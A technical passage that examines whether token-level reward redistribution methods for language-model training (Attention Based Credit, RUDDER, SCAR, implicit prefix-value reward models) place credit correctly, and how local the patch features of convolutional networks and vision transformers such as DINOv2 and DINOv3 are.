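Chan and colleagues prove that, with Attention Based Credit, a model that does as well as possible on the token rewards also does as well as possible on the original score. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the rewards land on the right tokens, because it would hold equally well if the score were divided among the tokens at random. A model can also fail to learn from badly placed rewards even when the optimum is unchanged.

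### Rewards that come from a potential

The proof relies on a theorem about reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learner. These rewards can easily teach the wrong thing. Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 for reaching a goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal, one move forward and one move back earn 1 point in total, so the best plan is to keep repeating them and never arrive. In a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, researchers rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it drove in circles around the starting point.

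Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the change in potential on each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, usually 1 for text. A move back now loses as much reward as the move forward gained. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other form of extra reward has this guarantee without further assumptions about the problem.

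The proof is short. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterward. When one adds up the extra rewards from $s$ to the end, all the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential at the end is zero, what remains is

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action available in $s$, the best action stays the best.

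In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far (the prefix), and the action is the next token. Each prefix has only one history, so *any* extra reward that depends only on the prefix is a difference of potentials, where the potential is the running total of that reward. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends almost entirely on its condition that all finished texts have the same potential. For example, a bonus of 1 for every "very" fits the formula, with the number of times the text has used "very" as the potential. The theorem doesn't apply, because finished texts have different potentials, and a model trained on this bonus would fill its answers with "very". *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier fix for tasks that end after a limited number of steps, which is to set the potential to zero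 at the last step so that the last reward cancels all the bonuses.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem only covers where learning should end up. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but starts from different estimates of $Q$. The potential can therefore speed up learning if it is good or slow it down if it is bad.

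The handicap can be severe. Forbes and colleagues trained an agent to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, with a bonus for visiting places it had rarely visited. They tested two ways of canceling the bonus by the end of an episode, both of which provably preserve the optimum. One gives the bonuses as usual and subtracts their sum at the last step. The other also subtracts the average bonus from each bonus along the way. In two of three settings, agents trained with the plain subtraction still took about 635 steps per episode, no better than agents with no bonus. With the average also subtracted, they took about 52. Agents that kept the bonus, which carries no such guarantee, took about 61. Forbes and colleagues suspect that the large penalty at the last step temporarily leads the agent to treat places it reaches late as bad.

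### Keeping the total of every text

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler argument that does not need a potential. It considers tasks in which the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. Two tasks are strictly return-equivalent if they differ only in how they distribute rewards and every episode has the same expected total reward in both. Every policy then has the same expected total in both tasks, so the same policies are optimal. Splitting an episode's total reward among its steps, in any proportions, produces a strictly return-equivalent task. *RUDDER* shows that potential-based shaping is a special case of this equivalence, after a constant adjustment to the potential.

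They keep this separate from the question of which split is best for learning. Their answer is the one that leaves no expected reward for later: as soon as the agent acts, it receives the full change in what it can expect. For text with a single final score $R$, the reward for token $t$ should on average be

$$r_t^{*}=\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid x,y_{\le t}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid x,y_{<t}\big].$$

This is the Δ_t that defined the decisive choice, with the alternatives drawn from the model's own distribution. In the example about Australia's capital, "Sydney" gets −0.6 and every later token gets 0. The expected reward of 0.6 at the start goes to the first token or to a baseline. The ideal redistribution therefore puts the reward on the decisive choices, but the guarantee about the optimum also holds for the worst redistribution.

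Two methods with the same guarantee can differ greatly in learning speed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared RUDDER with potential-based shaping on a task they designed to be hard for shaping. An agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two affect its total reward. As the delay grew, RUDDER learned the task exponentially faster than shaping. Results on 52 Atari games were more mixed, with RUDDER learning faster than ordinary PPO on 32 and slower on 20. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that redistribution can introduce "disturbing spurious reward signals".

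RUDDER estimates the ideal rewards by training a recurrent network to predict at every step what the final total reward will be, then rewarding each step by the change in that prediction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered using gradients but decided against it because, they argue, a gradient measures how the prediction would respond to a slight change in an action, not what the action contributed.

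### The proof for Attention Based Credit

Chan and colleagues base their proof on the shaping theorem. They need a potential whose change at token $i$ equals that token's reward, $\alpha_i r$, and they propose

$$\Phi(y_{\le t})=r\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i,$$

which is the score of the finished text times the share of attention on the tokens so far. The trouble is that the finished text doesn't exist yet. A potential has to be a function of the current state, and the same prefix can lead to texts with different scores.

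In the earlier example, the five words "The capital of Australia is" had 0.40 of the attention in total. If the model then writes "Sydney" and the text scores −1, the potential of those five words is −0.40. If it writes "Canberra" and the text scores +1 with the same attention shares, their potential is +0.40. Chan and colleagues note that the prefix determines the finished text under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable token, and that one could take expectations when the model samples. But models do sample during this kind of training, and the method distributes shares of the actual score, which differ from changes in an expected score.

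Greedy decoding doesn't fully fix the proof either. If the greedy continuation is "Canberra", the potential is +0.40 before the city and −0.60 after a deviation to "Sydney", a change of −1. But the method gives "Sydney" a reward of −0.20. The reward matches the change in potential only when the model follows its greedy path, and a proof of optimality has to compare that path with the alternatives. Another problem is that the potential of the finished text equals its score, so it varies from text to text.

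Forbes and colleagues extend the shaping theorem to potentials that can depend on anything, including the future. Their condition, for $\gamma=1$, is that the expected value of $\Phi_{\text{end}}-\Phi_t$ must not depend on the current action. For Attention Based Credit, that difference is the score times the attention on the tokens still to come, which depends on whether the model now writes "Sydney" or "Canberra". Their method for converting arbitrary bonuses into a safe form doesn't help, because it assumes that no bonus depends on later actions, and both the attention shares and the score they divide depend on them.

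Still, the proposition is right, because the shares add up to one. In the proposition, Chan and colleagues add the token rewards to the original score, which doubles every text's total. In the version with the setting $\beta$, the total stays at $r$. Neither version changes which texts are best. This argument doesn't depend on the shares coming from attention. It would also hold if the shares were equal or random, or if the first word of every answer got the whole score. The guarantee is therefore no evidence that the shares are in the right places.

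The same is true of *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which sets the shares much more carefully. It divides the score using Shapley values, a concept from cooperative game theory, with the phrases of a text as the players. The method blanks out different subsets of phrases and runs the reward model on what is left. A phrase's share is the average change in the score when it joins the others, over all the orders in which the phrases could join. Unlike attention weights, these shares can be negative, and they add up to the score by construction. The appendix sets out to show that the method is a case of potential-based shaping, but it never gives a potential. It shows only that every text keeps its total score, which is enough to preserve the optimum but would be equally true of any other division. Shapley values may well place the reward better than attention weights do, but this result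 is not evidence that they do.

### When one of two tokens decides

An example with two tokens shows how learning can still fail. For each token, the model picks A or B with probability 1/2 each. Each token has its own parameter, and raising it makes A more likely there. The gradient of the log-probability is +1/2 if the model picked A and −1/2 if it picked B. Only one token, the decisive one, affects the score, which is 1 if the model picks A there and 0 otherwise. Subtracting a baseline of 1/2 from the score gives +1/2 or −1/2.

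Suppose token 1 alone determines the score, and the method gives the two tokens credit weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to 2. If the model picks A at token 1, the update there is $w_1\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12$. If it picks B, both factors of $\tfrac12$ become negative, so the update is the same. Every sample therefore raises the parameter by $w_1/4$. At token 2, the choice doesn't affect the score, so the update is randomly $+w_2/4$ or $-w_2/4$.

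| Credit weights (token 1, token 2) | Average update on token 1 | Noise on token 1 (standard deviation) | Noise on token 2 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), uniform | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (2, 0), on the decisive token | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2), on the other token | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (2, 0) or (0, 2) at random for each text | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.35 |

Well-placed weights double the signal and remove the noise. If the weights fall on the wrong token, they remove the signal and double the noise, so the model never learns anything, however many texts it generates. Uniform credit has a milder problem because it keeps the signal, and more samples reduce the noise. In a text of 500 tokens with one decisive token, the 499 irrelevant updates together have a typical length of about 5.6, compared with 0.25 for the signal. Averaging over about 500 texts reduces the noise to the size of the signal.

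The random weights help explain experiments that shuffle credit. Over many texts, they give the decisive token its fair share of the credit, so they keep the average signal of uniform credit but add noise. A method that consistently credits the wrong tokens can therefore do worse than its own shuffled version. If a method only ties with its shuffled version, its placement may be no better than random, but it is probably not systematically wrong.

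How much harm misplaced weights can do depends on the limits a method sets. GRAIL never gives a token less than half of the usual update, so a decisive token that it misses still gets a signal of 1/8 in this example. P2T only adds a bonus to the credit that every token already has. The weights in SGA-Flow-GRPO can fall almost to zero, so the model may learn almost nothing from a region that the gradient map wrongly excludes.

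Weights can also push training in the wrong direction, which is worse than removing the signal. The guarantee about totals doesn't cover them, because they change the update directly instead of splitting a fixed reward. Each token in the example still moves in the right direction or stays put if the weights are positive and depend only on position, but it can move in the wrong direction if they depend on the content and the result. Suppose that picking A at some token leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and picking B 40% of the time, and that a method triples the weight of that token in wrong solutions that used A. The average weighted credit for A is $0.6\times0.5-0.4\times0.5\times3=-0.3$. For B, whose weight stays at 1, it is $0.4\times0.5-0.6\times0.5=-0.1$. Training then makes the better choice less likely. Both weights, 1 and 3, are well within the range of 0.5 to 5 that GRAIL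 allows. The mathematics doesn't rule out errors this lopsided, but whether any real method makes them has to be tested.

### Too early is worse than too late

Redistributed rewards behave differently, because a token's credit is the sum of the rewards from that token onward. Suppose the method puts the whole score on one of the two tokens, and the baseline is the average reward still to come.

| Decisive token | Token that gets the reward | Average update on the decisive token | Noise on the other token |
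|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 (too late) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 (too early) | 0 | 1/4 |

A reward placed after the decisive token still counts toward that token's credit. This adds some noise, but the result is no worse than with a single score at the end of the text. A reward placed before the decisive token is never included in its credit. If token 2 is decisive and the reward is placed on token 1, for example, the reward gives the model no training signal for its choice of token 2.

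Each text's total reward is the same in all of these cases, so the theorem applies throughout, and the optimal policy in the last row is still to pick A at token 2. The learner can't find it because it leaves earlier rewards out of each token's credit. That is normally harmless, since a choice can't affect a reward the model has already received. But here the reward on token 1 depends on token 2, which the model writes later. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution causal if each reward depends only on what has happened so far. Attention shares are not causal, and neither are Shapley values that compare a phrase with the phrases after it. Crediting every token with the full total would bring the signal back, but then how the method split the score would make no difference.

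So for redistributed rewards, it matters whether the misplaced reward lands before or after the decisive token, while credit weights lose signal whenever they fall on any other token. In the sentence about Sydney, the 40% of the penalty on the words before the city never reaches "Sydney", but the 40% on the full stop still reaches it in full, even though that placement looks like the more obvious mistake.

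This may be why Attention Based Credit works as well as it does. Cao and colleagues report that it tends to concentrate rewards near the end of the text, and in their example a large share goes to the final full stop. If all the reward went to the last token, the method would be the same as ordinary training with one score. The setting $\beta$ also provides some protection, because the reward it keeps at the end reaches every token.

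In practice, PPO gives late rewards less weight. At a common setting of 5% less per token, a reward that arrives 20 tokens late counts for only 36% of its full value, unless PPO's second network has already learned to predict it.

### Why whole-output training doesn't fix the parts

The example took the credit values as given. In practice, networks produce them, and most reward models learn only from judgments of whole outputs. This training provides little information about how to divide the score among the tokens.

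The problem is easiest to see in implicit reward models, which have no separate output for the score. They compare two language models, one trained on the feedback ($\pi_\phi$) and a fixed reference ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$), and take as the score how much more probable the text is under the trained one:

$$r(x,y)=\kappa\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\kappa\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

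where $\kappa$ sets the scale. Since the score is already a sum over tokens, it is tempting to use each term as that token's reward. But as Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out, training only ever constrains the sum. They describe the token scores as "weakly identified".

Suppose the training data has the answers "Canberra." and "Sydney.", one labeled correct and the other wrong, and the network fits the labels with totals of +2 and −2. It could put +2 and −2 on the cities and 0 on the full stops. It could equally put 0 on both cities and +2 and −2 on the full stops, because the network has read the city by the time it gets there. Both versions have the same totals and the same training loss. In general, one can take any function $h$ of the prefix that is zero at the start and at the end, and change the token scores to

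$$r'_t=r_t+h(y_{\le t})-h(y_{<t})$$

without changing the score of any text. This is the shaping formula again. The changes that are harmless to the optimum are also invisible to a network that learns from totals, so the freedom that makes the guarantee so general is the same freedom that leaves the token scores undetermined.

The log-ratio form limits how a text's score can be divided among its tokens, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one. If the scores of every possible text were known, the token terms would be fixed, since a probability distribution over whole texts determines the probability of each next token. Each term would then be the change in a kind of average score over the reference model's continuations, which is a sensible measure of credit. But training covers only a handful of texts per prompt, with one label each, which leaves a lot of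 room for scores to end up on the wrong tokens.

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, acknowledge that token-level implicit rewards are not unique under shaping, and adopt the log-ratio version as a convention. They also found that of the 20% of tokens with the most credit early in training, only 33.6% were still in the top 20% at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance. They think the early estimates are noisy and the ranking settles later, which would explain earlier reports of high implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks. The ranking does settle by their measure, but they compare each checkpoint with the final one, so the measure was almost certain to show this, and a stable ranking can still give credit to the wrong tokens.

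Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a related failure, which they call explaining away. If the last state of an episode stores everything needed to predict the total reward, a network can base its prediction on that state alone, and the action that caused the result gets no credit. Similarly, a reward model could base its prediction on a full stop alone if the full stop's activation stores whether the sentence is true.

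### Learning the value of each prefix

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to train on the parts directly, but without labeling them. Their Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) learns to predict from every prefix whether the answer will turn out correct. It keeps the log-ratios but averages them over the tokens so far,

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\kappa}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

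and trains this number at every position, toward a positive value if the finished solution was correct and a negative one if it was wrong.

Training can label every prefix of a wrong solution "wrong", even though most of its steps may be fine, because each label is one sample of what happens when the model continues from that prefix. The prefix "The capital of Australia is" appears in both correct and wrong answers, so it ends up with a middling value, while "The capital of Australia is Sydney" appears only in wrong ones and gets a low value. Because every prefix has a label, the training loss would penalize a network at "Sydney" if it lowered its predicted value only at the full stop. The reward for a token is then the change in value from one prefix to the next, the same kind of difference that RUDDER uses.

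To test this, Gao and colleagues trained several reward models on solutions to mathematics and coding problems and gave them two tasks. One was to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 complete solutions, which depends only on the total. The other was ProcessBench, where a model must find the step where a solution goes wrong. The table compares IPVRM with an implicit process reward model that uses the same log-ratios but learns only from the total.

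| Base model | Picking solutions, total only (accuracy, %) | Picking solutions, IPVRM (accuracy, %) | Finding errors, total only (F1) | Finding errors, IPVRM (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

On three of the four models, the two are nearly tied at judging whole solutions, yet IPVRM is 3 to 8 points better at finding errors. This would be expected if training on totals makes the totals accurate but leaves the parts poorly determined. But the solutions in ProcessBench are formatted differently from the training data, so some of the gap may come from how well each model handles unfamiliar text. The gap is also smallest on the largest model, and an F1 of 46 out of 100 is still a poor basis for deciding which step to penalize.

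An ablation gives further evidence that judging a whole solution and judging its parts are different skills. When Gao and colleagues gave later prefixes more weight in training, the Qwen3-0.6B version got better at picking solutions on the MATH-500 benchmark (46.5%, against 45.2% with equal weights) but worse at finding errors (37.2, against 39.1). Giving earlier prefixes more weight lowered the first score to 43.1% and raised the second to 40.1.

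Good prefix values can still produce poor token rewards, because the difference between two nearly equal estimates can be mostly error. To test this, Gao and colleagues cut solutions off at random points, tried the five most probable next tokens, and let the model finish each one. Across 2,500 such branches, the prefix value predicted success moderately well, with an AUC of 0.64, but the change in value from the new token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. They point out that one token rarely decides a long solution, and that outcomes are very noisy with only one continuation per branch, so even perfect token rewards might have shown a weak correlation. Still, the result gives no evidence that the differences identify the decisive tokens.

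The method also has a remaining mismatch, because IPVRM trains the average $\bar v_t$ but computes token rewards as differences of the *sum*, $t\,\bar v_t$. If the average stays at 1 throughout a solution, the prediction of success never changes, yet the sum grows by 1 with every token, so each token gets a reward of 1. Gao and colleagues standardize the values before using them, which should reduce this effect. They state that the differences are not differences in probability, call them a "local shaping signal", and keep the checked final answer as part of the reward. Used this way with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, the signal raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 14.5% to 16.3%.

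## Measurements of what image features depend on

Misplaced credit does the most damage when a method consistently puts it on the wrong part, so it matters which parts of the input each activation depends on. Direct measurements in image networks show that convolutional features depend on a smaller area of the image than the architecture allows, while a patch token in a vision transformer can hold information about the whole image.

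### Receptive fields in convolutional networks

A convolutional network computes each number, or unit, in a layer from a small window of the layer below, often 3 by 3 positions. With windows of that size, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 by 5, and one in the third on 7 by 7. The theoretical receptive field of a unit is the set of all pixels that could affect it. Its effective receptive field is the set of pixels that affect it noticeably.

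Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measure the influence of pixel $p$ on unit $i$ by the gradient

$$I_i(p)=\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_p},$$

where $h_i$ is the value of the unit and $x_p$ that of the pixel. A single backward pass gives the result for all pixels. The experimenter sets the gradient to 1 at the chosen unit and to 0 at every other unit in its layer, then propagates it down to the image. Since the result varies from image to image, they average over many inputs.

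In the simplest case, the image is one row of pixels and each layer adds up three neighboring values with equal weight. The gradient at each pixel equals the number of paths from that pixel to the unit. These counts are 1, 1, 1 with one layer; 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 with two; and 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 with three. In a two-dimensional image, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so with three layers the central pixel has 49 paths to the unit and a corner pixel has one. The central 3-by-3 square contains 9 of the 49 pixels in the theoretical receptive field but has about half of the total influence.

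As the number of layers $n$ grows, the counts approach a Gaussian curve. For windows of width $k$ with equal weights, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}},$$

which is $\sqrt{2n/3}$ for 3-by-3 windows. The theoretical width, $2n+1$, grows in proportion to the depth, but the effective width grows only with its square root.

| Layers of 3-by-3 convolution | Theoretical width (pixels) | Standard deviation of influence (pixels) | Four standard deviations as a share of the theoretical width |
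|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 2 | 62% |
| 24 | 49 | 4 | 33% |
| 96 | 193 | 8 | 17% |

This derivation leaves out the nonlinear steps between layers, but Luo and colleagues found nearly Gaussian shapes in untrained networks that include them. They also trained a network to label the parts of street scenes. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, and its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to almost 150 afterward.

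That is local compared with 505 pixels but still much wider than one output position. This network has one output position for every 16 pixels, so each position's effective field spans about nine positions. If a method read rewards there, a malformed hand could still cause a low reward four positions away, but probably not on the far side of the picture. Credit from such a network would therefore be blurred but would usually land near its source.

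A feature can also have a small field and still lose the exact position of what it detects. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) found in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training* that many filters in trained networks had become close to plain averages over their window. This happened in every layer but the first of VGG11, a standard network, when they trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. An average changes little when an object moves within the window, so such a feature could respond to a sixth finger without showing which finger it is.

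### Whether patch tokens stay local

In a vision transformer, the theoretical receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on, so if a patch token stays local, that locality must come from training.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured effective receptive fields in both vision transformers and convolutional networks, using the size of the gradient at the central position, averaged over all channels and 32 images. The fields grew gradually with depth in the convolutional networks but became much more global about halfway through the transformers. A patch's own pixels still had a strong influence in the transformers, because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it. This influence was far weaker when they measured the output of the attention step before the addition.

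The training objective also matters. A vision transformer can classify an image from the class token alone or from the average of all the patch tokens. Raghu and colleagues trained models both ways and measured which parts of the image each final-layer token most resembled. They used centered kernel alignment, which compares two sets of vectors by whether the same images are similar to each other in both. Interior tokens were most similar to their own patches in models trained with a class token, but were much less localized in models trained with averaging.

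They then trained simple classifiers on individual tokens, with ten labeled images per class. Single patch tokens from the class-token network did poorly. In the averaging network, a single token from the highest layers did about as well as all the tokens pooled. This makes sense because averaging trains every patch token to encode the image's class, while a class token gives the network a separate place to store it.

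In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) got a result that seems to contradict this. Their network did have a class token. They applied the network's class-token classifier, without retraining it, to each patch token in the last layer. Averaged across patch positions, a single patch token gave the right class for 75.75% of ImageNet images. The best patch position reached 80.16%, and the class token reached 84.20%.

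The two papers agree about the earlier layers. Ghiasi and colleagues show a fifth-layer feature that responds to gravel but not to the lizard sitting on it, and a last-layer feature for shopping carts that is active almost evenly across the image. They also kept the class token out of the first 11 of the 12 layers and inserted a constant vector in its place at the last one. The network still classified 78.61% of images correctly, so it can gather most of the global information in the last layer.

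Much of the stark contrast that Ghiasi and colleagues report between their finding and the earlier paper's comes from the difference in tests. A similarity score reflects whatever makes up most of the vector, while a classifier uses only a few directions in it. Suppose 700 of a token's 768 numbers describe its own patch and the other 68 describe the class of the image. The token will resemble its own patch, and a classifier that uses those 68 numbers will still identify the object.

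The poor results of the single-token classifiers in the earlier paper are harder to explain this way, because those classifiers were also trained to predict the class. But they were trained on only ten examples per class, while the later paper used the classifier learned during the network's own training. The networks also differed, since the single-token tests used 32-pixel patches in one paper and 16-pixel patches in the other. I think the most likely explanation is that patch tokens in class-token networks stay mostly local until the last layer, which adds enough global information for a well-fitted classifier to use.

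The change in the last layer plausibly happens because the training loss of a class-token classifier never uses that layer's patch outputs. The same weights process all the tokens, so the patches go through a computation that only has to work for the class token. A reward read from those outputs could be nearly the same at a malformed hand and at a blank wall, so it would be safer to read it from an earlier layer.

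### Background patches that describe the whole image

DINOv2, the network behind the adversarial patch reward, has separate training objectives for its patch tokens and its class token. Some patch tokens, mostly in plain background, still lose their local content. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* identifies these tokens by their norm (vector length), which is about ten times that of other patch tokens. They made up 2.37% of patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model, or about six in an image of 256 patches. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

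The researchers trained simple linear models on single tokens to find out what the tokens contained.

| What the linear model predicts | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy, %) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class (accuracy, %) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Aircraft model (accuracy, %) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
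| Car model (accuracy, %) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Bird species (accuracy, %) | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |

A high-norm token contains little information about its own patch, but it is nearly as good as the class token for identifying a car. Ordinary tokens also contain information from outside their own patches. A randomly chosen one gave the right ImageNet class for 65.8% of images, although some of the chosen tokens' patches lay on the object itself.

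These tokens would do the most harm in a method that penalizes the patch with the lowest score. A linear scorer multiplies each vector by fixed weights, so without normalization it will tend to give its most extreme scores to the longest vectors, which in the portrait with six fingers are likely to come from patches of the wall.

The position of these tokens is also close to arbitrary. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced them to a handful of neurons, fewer than ten in the layer where the tokens appear. For each of these neurons, they copied the highest activation to a chosen patch and set the activation to zero everywhere else. The high-norm token moved to that patch, and they could arrange several such tokens in the shape of a heart. A reward read from these tokens would therefore have moved across the image even though the image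 had not changed.

Switching the neurons off does not solve the problem, because the network has to store this information somewhere. When Jiang and colleagues switched them off in OpenCLIP, a network trained on images with captions, its ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* adds a few register tokens to the input to hold information that the network would otherwise store in high-norm patches. These tokens belong to no patch, and the network discards them at the end. After training with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared from all three kinds of network tested. With DINOv2, the score of a method that finds objects from patch features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark. With OpenCLIP, it fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

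Jiang and colleagues got a similar effect without retraining by adding one blank token to a trained network and moving the high activations there. DINOv2's segmentation score rose from 48.2 to 49.1, matching the version trained with registers. This score measures how well simple classifiers can label each part of an image from its patch tokens.

Registers make patch tokens cleaner, but they can make it harder to trace a score for the whole image back to the patches. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, let the class token attend only to patches or only to registers in the last layer of DINOv2. The patches alone gave almost the same output as the full set of tokens in the two smaller models, but not in the two larger ones. In the largest, the registers alone came closer to the full output than the patches did. For one image,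 the contribution of the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, so the two were practically unrelated. The attention map over the patches looked clean, but dividing the score according to that map would have credited patches that had little to do with it.

### Patch tokens that drift during training

Patch tokens can lose their local content without developing high norms, which are easy to detect. *DINOv3* (2025) describes the training of a successor to DINOv2 that has 6.7 billion parameters and four registers. Its patch token norms stayed stable and its ImageNet accuracy kept improving, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 training steps and eventually fell below its early level. Over the same period, the patch tokens became more similar to the class token and to unrelated patches.

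The DINOv3 team's remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an early checkpoint from before the decline. Let $X_S$ be the matrix of patch vectors from the network in training, each scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ the same matrix from the early checkpoint. The additional loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Gram}}=\left\lVert X_SX_S^{\top}-X_GX_G^{\top}\right\rVert_F^2.$$

Each product contains the similarity of every pair of patches in the image. The loss therefore keeps the pattern of similarities close to the early one while letting the vectors change. The team added it after a million training steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. The score on the ADE20k benchmark rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the early checkpoint processed images at twice the resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, uses the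 same remedy.

Gram anchoring makes patch tokens more useful for segmentation, but it doesn't guarantee that a reward read from one of them depends only on that part of the image. The loss constrains the similarities between patch vectors, while a reward depends on the vectors themselves. Rotating all the patch vectors of an image together leaves every similarity unchanged. If the rotation depended on something elsewhere in the image, the loss would stay the same, but the score from a scorer with fixed weights would change at every patch. There is no evidence that DINOv3 rotates its patch vectors this way.

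"Local" can also mean two things, which *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures separately. One is whether a simple linear model can recover a patch's colors, edges and texture from its token. The other is whether the tokens of a small crop match the tokens from the corresponding part of the full image. The paper uses these tests to study the patch objective of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which hides some patches and trains the network to predict what a slowly updated copy of itself computes for them.

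Adding this objective had opposite effects in smaller and larger models. In the two smaller models, matching accuracy at the last layer fell by 11.8 and 16.9 percentage points, while color and texture remained about as easy to recover. In the two larger models, matching improved by 3.3 and 4.0 points, but every measure of appearance got worse at the last layer.

Gram anchoring did not restore both properties either. In a smaller model, Weng and colleagues raised matching accuracy from 24.8% to 30.1% with the standard method, and to 40.8% with an anchor from a network trained without the patch objective. In a larger model, the second anchor made color and texture easier to recover but worsened matching. A patch reward needs both properties because the token must contain enough detail to reveal a sixth finger and differ enough from tokens elsewhere for the score to stay on the hand. A good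 segmentation score guarantees neither, since labeling a region "person" does not require counting fingers.

### Blocking the path from the class token

Ma and colleagues looked for where global information enters the patches. Using the simplified layer described earlier, they proved that patches become more like the class token if each gives it at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention in every layer. The largest difference between a patch and the class token, relative to the class token's length, is multiplied by at most $1-\varepsilon/2$ in each layer. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, at most 29% of the original difference is left after 24 layers. The proof assumes that the class token's direction stays the same across layers, but in real models it changes.

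The order of events in DINOv2's large model fits this account. Around layers 13 to 15, the affected background patches attended unusually strongly to the class token. Their norms rose sharply a few layers later, and the class token then began to attend heavily to them.

To test whether the first step causes the others, Ma and colleagues limited how much attention a patch could give the class token. The average norm of the affected patches fell from 523 without a limit to 173 with a limit of 0.1, and to 124 when this attention was blocked. The norm of patches on objects fell only from 57 to 51. Attention to the class token is clearly a major cause of the high norms in this network, but the affected patches still had more than twice the usual norm without it. In OpenCLIP, blocking it reduced the norms by only 18%, so other causes must matter more there.

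Blocking the path in a trained network helps with some tasks. In the largest DINOv2 model, it raised the share of photos in which a standard method correctly located an object from 52.4% to 62.1%, compared with 64.8% for the version trained with registers. In the next largest, the share rose only from 60.1% to 61.7%. Ma and colleagues argue for restricting the path throughout training, but they tested only changes to networks that were already trained. Patches in a network trained with the path restricted would still attend to one another, so information about the hand could reach the wall patches directly.

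### Dependence is not relevance to the score

An effective receptive field shows which parts of an image influence a feature, but a reward may depend on only part of that feature. Suppose the vector at a wall patch has two numbers, the first depending on the wall and the second on the hand. A receptive field averaged over both numbers shows influence from the wall and the hand. A reward that weights the first number by 0 and the second by 1 depends only on the hand. A developer would therefore need the gradient of the reward at that patch, not the gradient of the average feature.

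Even that gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the reward at a patch is −1 for any clearly malformed hand and 0 for a normal one. Slightly changing the pixels of a six-fingered hand leaves it malformed, so the gradient there is about zero, even though repairing the hand would raise the reward by 1. Averaging over images can also hide dependence, because the high-norm patches appear in different places in different images.

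The earlier test of repairing the hand and rescoring the wall avoids these problems. Extended to every region $p$ and every patch $i$, it gives a table of changes in reward:

$$D_{ip}=r_i(x_{p\to x'})-r_i(x).$$

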